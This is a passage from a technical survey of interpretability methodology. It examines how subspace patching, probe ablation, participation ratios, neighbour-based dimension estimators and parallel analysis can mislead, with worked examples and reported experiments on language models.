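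A method that searches for the largest effect will find directions that, when patched, have a larger effect than replacing the whole input. The most common such method is distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the other input's answer. Its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the effect grows. At the last residual stream before the prediction, patching the whole code has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Across 14 models, directions trained with cross-entropy had median effects 1.6 to 3.0 times as large as that. When the objective was instead to match the effect of replacing the input, the trained directions came within a median of 3% of it, so the excess comes mainly from the objective.

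Earlier in the network, patching the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole code at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. At 4,300 of them, patching the whole code had no significant positive effect, though the trained direction's effect was also small at most of these. A map of where patching such directions has an effect can therefore include many places that contribute nothing when the network runs normally.

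*Whose Effect Is It?* proposes a check in three steps:

1. Patch the whole code at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and take the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

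The check also repeats the patch with the attention weights held fixed, because much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. It needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. In one example, a small Qwen model judged a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". For "sweet" at layer 8, the learned direction and the whole code had nearly equal effects (a ratio of 0.97). For "cherished" at layer 10, the ratio was 8.5, and fixing the attention weights removed 89% of the learned effect. The check rejects the feed-forward direction in Makelov and colleagues' results at the third step and gives a ratio of 1.14 for the residual-stream direction.

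The search for minimal viable subspaces should be less prone to inflating effects, because it is optimized to match the unmodified model's predictions. It could still find a subspace that relies on a dormant direction, as the three-unit network shows. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, where Kean and Boix-Adsera searched.

### Removing one copy of the information

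Ablation can instead understate what the network uses when a layer holds the same information in several directions. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from the codes, and then remove the direction it uses. If task performance hardly falls, they conclude that the network doesn't need the variable.

To test whether this removes the variable at all, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited codes. In every case tested, the new probe was about as accurate as the original. In one small network that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for the language of a text. Removing a subspace that captured differences between languages disrupted the original classifier, but a retrained one could still identify the language.

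In Jiang's example, a network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y from this. The network fails if its later layers read the first coordinate, even though y is still present, but its output doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the network could do the task without y.

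If performance collapses when a direction is removed, the later layers need that direction. A small drop is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that another copy of the information remains.

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the variable more thoroughly. This method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then ran each network with all of these directions removed and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

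The conclusions for two tasks, tracking odd and even counts and combining reorderings of three objects, changed completely when the whole set of directions was removed instead of just one. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4%. The sets averaged between 66 and 100 of the 128 dimensions. For nested brackets, the comparison was clearer with 32 directions than with 100, because removing 100 random directions already reduced accuracy greatly. With 32 directions removed, a small transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions.

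The method is less complete in larger models. In two pretrained models with 768 dimensions, removing 256 directions eliminated 71% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy on odd and even counts, but in most runs at this scale a new probe could still predict the target variable above chance. Linear probes can also miss information stored in a nonlinear form. For example, after Jiang removed 23 directions from one small network, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet the network did the task as well as before.

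## Tests with a known answer, and the effects of sample size, noise and coordinates

Nobody knows the true dimension of a trained network's codes, so researchers cannot check an estimate against it. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence, because both may have the same bias. Researchers therefore test their methods on synthetic data. They draw a few hidden variables, map them into many coordinates with a fixed function, and see whether the method recovers the number of hidden variables, as Zheng and colleagues did for active units. Such tests have revealed large errors from small samples and noise. Dependence on coordinates is easier to detect, because researchers can rewrite a network in new coordinates without changing what it computes and see whether the estimate changes.

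### The smallest bottleneck between two views

In February 2026, Gulati and colleagues tested a method that defines dimension by prediction. It needs two views of the same situation, X and Y, such as earlier and later frames of a video. Their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = E[log₂ (p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))]

is the number of bits that each view provides about the other. Two encoders compress the views to k numbers each. The task-relevant dimension is the smallest k at which the compressed views still share all the information that the originals shared.

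The probabilities in this formula are unknown for real data, so the method trains a network called a critic to score true pairs higher than mismatched ones. The better the critic separates them, the higher the estimate of mutual information.

Gulati and colleagues compared three critics on two synthetic problems. In the first, each view had four hidden variables, each correlated at 0.71 with its partner in the other view. In the second, each view had one hidden variable, and the pairs formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. Fixed random networks mapped each view's hidden variables into 500 coordinates.

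| Critic | Score for a pair | Estimate, four variables | Estimate, one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated | T(x, y) | none | none |
| Separable | g(x) · h(y) | 5 | about 7 |
| Hybrid | T(g(x), h(y)) | 4 | 1 |

The concatenated critic has no bottleneck, so it gives no estimate of the dimension. The separable critic has a bottleneck, but it can combine the two codes only through a dot product. If uᵢ and vᵢ are partner variables in the first problem, the ideal score contains the products uᵢvᵢ and the squares uᵢ² and vᵢ². A dot product of two four-number codes can produce the products but not the squares.

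Two extra coordinates would be enough to add the squares exactly, and in the experiments one was enough to reach the full mutual information. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the encoders do this by placing the codes on a sphere. For a single Gaussian variable, they calculated that codes on a circle come within about 0.04 bits of the true value. The separable critic therefore measures how many coordinates a dot product needs, which can exceed the number of variables. The hybrid critic passes both codes to a small network that can compute the squares itself.

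Trying many values of k is slow because each one requires new training. A faster method trains a single hybrid model with k = 64, computes the covariance matrix between the outputs of its two encoders, and takes the participation ratio of the matrix's singular values. With about 1,000 samples, this method gave the correct dimension for both problems. (The same calculation produced the separable critic's estimate of about 7.) The method failed when each variable carried too little information or there were too few samples to cover all the hidden directions.

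This shortcut works in experiments, but the objective does not guarantee that it will. The small network after the bottleneck could undo any rescaling of the codes, so the objective does not determine the singular values.

The method requires paired views, so a researcher with a single dataset has to split it into two views, and different splits can give different dimensions. The views also need some independent noise. Two exact views of the same continuous variable share infinitely many bits, so the estimate would not plateau.

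Videos of pendulums split naturally into earlier and later frames, and the dimension of the pendulum's state is known. A single pendulum's state consists of an angle and its rate of change, and a double pendulum has two of each. Gulati and colleagues used two earlier frames as one view and two later frames as the other, and recovered the expected dimensions of 2 and 4.

One could apply the method to a language model by pairing a hidden code with the next word of the text. This would measure the dimension of the information in the codes that predicts the next word. It would not show that the model's later layers use that information, because the encoders and critic are separate networks.

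### Small samples and the participation ratio

The participation ratio estimated from n centred codes cannot exceed n − 1, however large the true value is, because the codes span at most n − 1 dimensions. The estimate is too low even when it is well below that limit.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the codes have mean zero and vary with variance 1 along each of m directions. The denominator of the participation ratio, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, equals the average of (x · y)² over independent pairs of codes x and y. Its true value is m. An estimate from n codes averages over all n² pairs, including n pairs that match a code with itself. For those, the squared product is about m² instead of m, so the average becomes about m + m²/n. The numerator is about m² in either case, which gives

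estimated ratio ≈ m² / (m + m²/n) = 1 / (1/m + 1/n)

| True ratio | Estimate from 100 codes | From 1,000 codes | From 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 909 |

The bias is negligible when the true ratio is far below the number of codes. Otherwise it also makes the estimated differences between layers too small. With 100 codes, a layer with a true ratio of 1,000 appears to have fewer than three times as many directions as a layer with a true ratio of 50, although its true ratio is 20 times as large.

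Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule for brain recordings, which cover only some of the neurons. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons,

1 / estimated ratio ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true ratio

In an artificial network, researchers can record every coordinate of a layer, so usually only the number of inputs causes a bias.

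The correction omits pairs that match a code with itself and averages over the rest. If the mean is unknown, the formula also contains products involving three or four codes. The correction then omits every combination that repeats a code, so it needs at least four inputs. For brain recordings, it also omits combinations that repeat a neuron. This makes the numerator and denominator unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, which matters only for very small samples.

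Chun and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the rule predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

They also tested the corrected estimate on four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans. It changed less than the other estimates as they removed inputs or neurons. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, because an estimate can be stable and still be wrong.

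Their last test used Llama 3's codes for the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low at every layer. Like the corrected ratio, it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it hid smaller differences between layers. An uncorrected profile can therefore help find a broad peak if every layer has the same number of inputs.

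### Noise and neighbour distances

Gulati and colleagues also measured how much noise raises neighbour-based estimates. They again mapped a few Gaussian variables into 500 coordinates, using 16,384 samples, and ran TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator that uses more neighbours. Without noise, both recovered the true dimension. With independent noise added to every coordinate, both estimates rose sharply towards 500.

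The mutual-information method still gave the correct dimension, but it had the advantage of receiving two views with independent noise, so it could ignore any variation that the views did not share. The neighbour-based estimators received one view at a time and could not separate noise from signal. If both views had contained the same noise, the mutual-information method would also have counted that noise as signal.

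Dimension estimates for a real language model's codes are also sensitive to noise. *Less is More* added noise to RoBERTa's 768-coordinate codes, for which a typical local estimate was about 7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, which moves a code by about 0.28 in total, raised the estimated dimension by more than one. With less noise, the average of the local estimates was fairly stable. The estimates also depended on the number of tokens and the neighbourhood size, so *Less is More* treats only relative changes as meaningful, such as those during fine-tuning.

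Measuring activations twice on the same inputs can remove much of the noise. Chun and colleagues replace each squared activation in the participation ratio with the product of its values in the two measurements. If the noise has mean zero and is independent between measurements, it contributes nothing to the product on average. Noise that both measurements share, such as a slow drift in a brain recording, remains.

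They also applied this version within small balls around each point to estimate the local dimension. On noisy synthetic data from a curved set, this estimate approached the true dimension as the balls shrank, while TwoNN gave a much higher one.

Most networks produce the same code every time they receive the same input, so there is no measurement noise to remove. A variational autoencoder is an exception when its codes are sampled. Two samples for each input would serve as the two measurements, and the corrected ratio would then describe the mean codes without the encoder's noise.

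### A true dimension of 100

Neighbour-based estimates can also fail without noise if the true dimension is high. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) tested three estimators, not including TwoNN, on a Gaussian cloud with 100 dimensions and 15,000 reference points. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave results well below 100. With very small neighbourhoods, an estimator based on the angles between neighbours also gave results that were too low, while one based on the distances among the neighbours gave results that were too high.

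More data would hardly help, because in 100 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many points. With any feasible sample size, a neighbourhood therefore covers a large part of the cloud, and the density within it is far from constant.

Domenichelli and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours for their main experiments because small neighbourhoods give unstable estimates. They point out that a stable estimate may not be local, and 1,000 neighbours are 7% of the reference set. In one layer of Pythia-6.9B, increasing the reference set from 12,000 to 15,000 texts changed the median estimate by only 2.5%. This is good evidence that the sample was large enough for a stable estimate, but not that the estimate was accurate.

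In Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the maximum-likelihood estimates were lower than those from the other two estimators and varied less between layers. This disagreement is partly explained by the test on the Gaussian cloud, where the same method gave estimates that were too low. The small variation in its estimates is therefore weak evidence that the dimension hardly changes between layers.

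### Changing coordinates without changing the function

Suppose we multiply every code in a layer by an invertible matrix A and make the next layer begin by multiplying by A⁻¹. The output is the same for every input, but the codes are now z′ = Az, and their covariance matrix is

Σ′ = AΣAᵀ

Changing the latent coordinates generally changes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the four-coordinate network, for example, we can divide z₁ by 100, multiply z₃ by 5 and adjust the decoder so that the network still computes the same function. The variances change from 100, 1, 0.04 and 0 to 0.01, 1, 1 and 0, so the participation ratio rises from 1.02 to 2.02.

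Rotations preserve the eigenvalues of Σ but can change the number of active coordinates. If one coordinate has a variance of 1 and another has none, rotating them by 45° gives each a variance of ½. With a threshold of 0.01, the number of active coordinates then rises from one to two. Counting active coordinates still makes sense for standard variational autoencoders, because training fixes the scale and axes of their coordinates.

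The eigenvalues of ΣG, the product of the activation covariance and the gradient covariance, do not change. The later layers now receive A⁻¹z′, so the Jacobian becomes J′ = JA⁻¹ and the gradient covariance becomes

G′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹

Multiplying the two matrices gives

Σ′G′ = AΣAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹ = AΣGA⁻¹

because Aᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity. If v is an eigenvector of ΣG with eigenvalue λ, then

Σ′G′(Av) = AΣGA⁻¹Av = AΣGv = λAv

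so λ is also an eigenvalue of Σ′G′, with eigenvector Av. The same argument with A⁻¹ in place of A shows that Σ′G′ has no other eigenvalues. In the rescaled four-coordinate network, the squared slopes are 0, 9, 4 and 25, and multiplying them by the new variances gives 0, 9, 4 and 0, as before.

This holds for finite samples too. The change of coordinates turns the matrix of centred codes X into AX and the matrix of gradients Y into (A⁻¹)ᵀY, so the product YᵀX, which gives the estimate, is unchanged. The eigenvalues still depend on the units of the output, since doubling every output multiplies them all by four.

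Retention and ablation tests are more sensitive to changes of coordinates than ΣG is. They use perpendicular projections, and a general matrix A, unlike a rotation, does not keep perpendicular directions perpendicular. The same subspace could therefore pass a retention test in one set of coordinates and fail it in another.

### Which changes a transformer allows

Not every matrix A can be used at every point in a transformer. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, sets out which changes can be made to the residual stream. These depend on how the model normalises the stream before each layer.

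Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called a gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotations and reflections preserve, and the gains can be moved into the next weight matrix. One can therefore rotate or reflect the residual stream without changing the model's output, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is changed to match. Some compression methods already do this.

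LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a rotation must also leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. A general invertible matrix would stretch some codes more than others, and the next layer could not undo this after either kind of normalisation.

The participation ratio, the effective rank and neighbour-based estimates are therefore the same for all these versions of the residual stream. Results can differ for methods that treat coordinates individually, such as searching for outlier coordinates or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Codes taken after normalisation need extra care, because moving the gains into the next matrix changes their spectrum.

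Attention heads allow more freedom in the choice of coordinates. Each head uses one matrix to compute vectors called values, takes weighted averages of them, and applies a part of the output matrix W_O to the result. Nothing nonlinear happens to the values between the two matrices, so one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the part of W_O by its inverse without changing the head's output. The participation ratio of the values can therefore change even though the model computes the same function.

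This also affects the analysis by Wang and colleagues, who split the variance of attention outputs into a factor from the heads and a factor from W_O. The choice of matrix can change the split between these factors, but it doesn't change the spectrum of the final output.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis chooses the number of principal components by comparing real data with shuffled data. The version that Karasan studied in August 2026 works as follows:

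1. Compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the codes.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate separately across the codes. This keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys most of the covariance between coordinates.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Starting from the largest, keep each real eigenvalue that exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterparts, and stop at the first that does not.

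On average, the covariance matrix of the shuffled data has the same diagonal as Σ and zeros elsewhere. A rotation changes that diagonal but not the eigenvalues of Σ, so the same eigenvalues are compared with a different baseline.

Karasan gives an example in which all the codes vary along a single direction with variance λ. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at λ, so the real eigenvalue does not exceed the shuffled one and the method keeps no components. Rotating the codes so that they vary along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) gives the three coordinates variances of 4λ/9, 4λ/9 and λ/9. Shuffling the coordinates separately removes their covariances on average. The real eigenvalue is still λ, so with at least 40 codes the method keeps one component.

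To see how often this happens, Karasan rotated the residual streams of four language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using one fixed rotation per model and the same random shuffles before and after it. The number of components changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 combinations of a model and a short text from a question-answering dataset. The codes were centred but not standardised, so the rotation changed the eigenvalues of the real data only by rounding error. The comparison with shuffled data must therefore have caused the changes in the number of components.

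A second version standardised each coordinate first. Rotations changed the number of components for a median of 76% of texts across model and dataset combinations. Repeating the shuffles with a different random seed and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts (6%).

In this version, rotations changed the number of components by a median of two, from a typical count of 39, and by at most 12, across five models and five rotations of each. These changes still affected results that depended on the chosen subspace. Karasan used the subspace to score whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and classified the texts with a fixed threshold. Rotations changed a median of 26% of these classifications, while a new random seed without a rotation changed none of the 1,200 compared.

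Two alternative scores do not depend on the rotation; rotations changed them by less than one part in ten million. One uses the leading components that account for 90% of the variance, and the other uses all components but gives less weight to those with little variance. Both scores separated texts with and without the evidence about as well as parallel analysis did. Median separation was 0.70 and 0.71 for the two scores and 0.70 for parallel analysis, where 0.5 is chance.

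A better way of shuffling cannot solve the problem for models with RMSNorm. Karasan proves that if a method builds comparison data from the codes alone, preserves the exact set of values in every coordinate and gives consistent results under all rotations, it cannot change the covariance. Such a method would have to preserve the values along every direction, and those values determine the whole set of codes. A method can instead stop preserving the exact values, for example by comparing the codes with Gaussian noise that has the same total variance in every set of coordinates.

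The figure of 1,141 comes from one rotation per model, of a kind that tends to spread variance evenly across coordinates. Other rotations might change fewer counts, but even one changed count shows that the count depends on more than the function the model computes.
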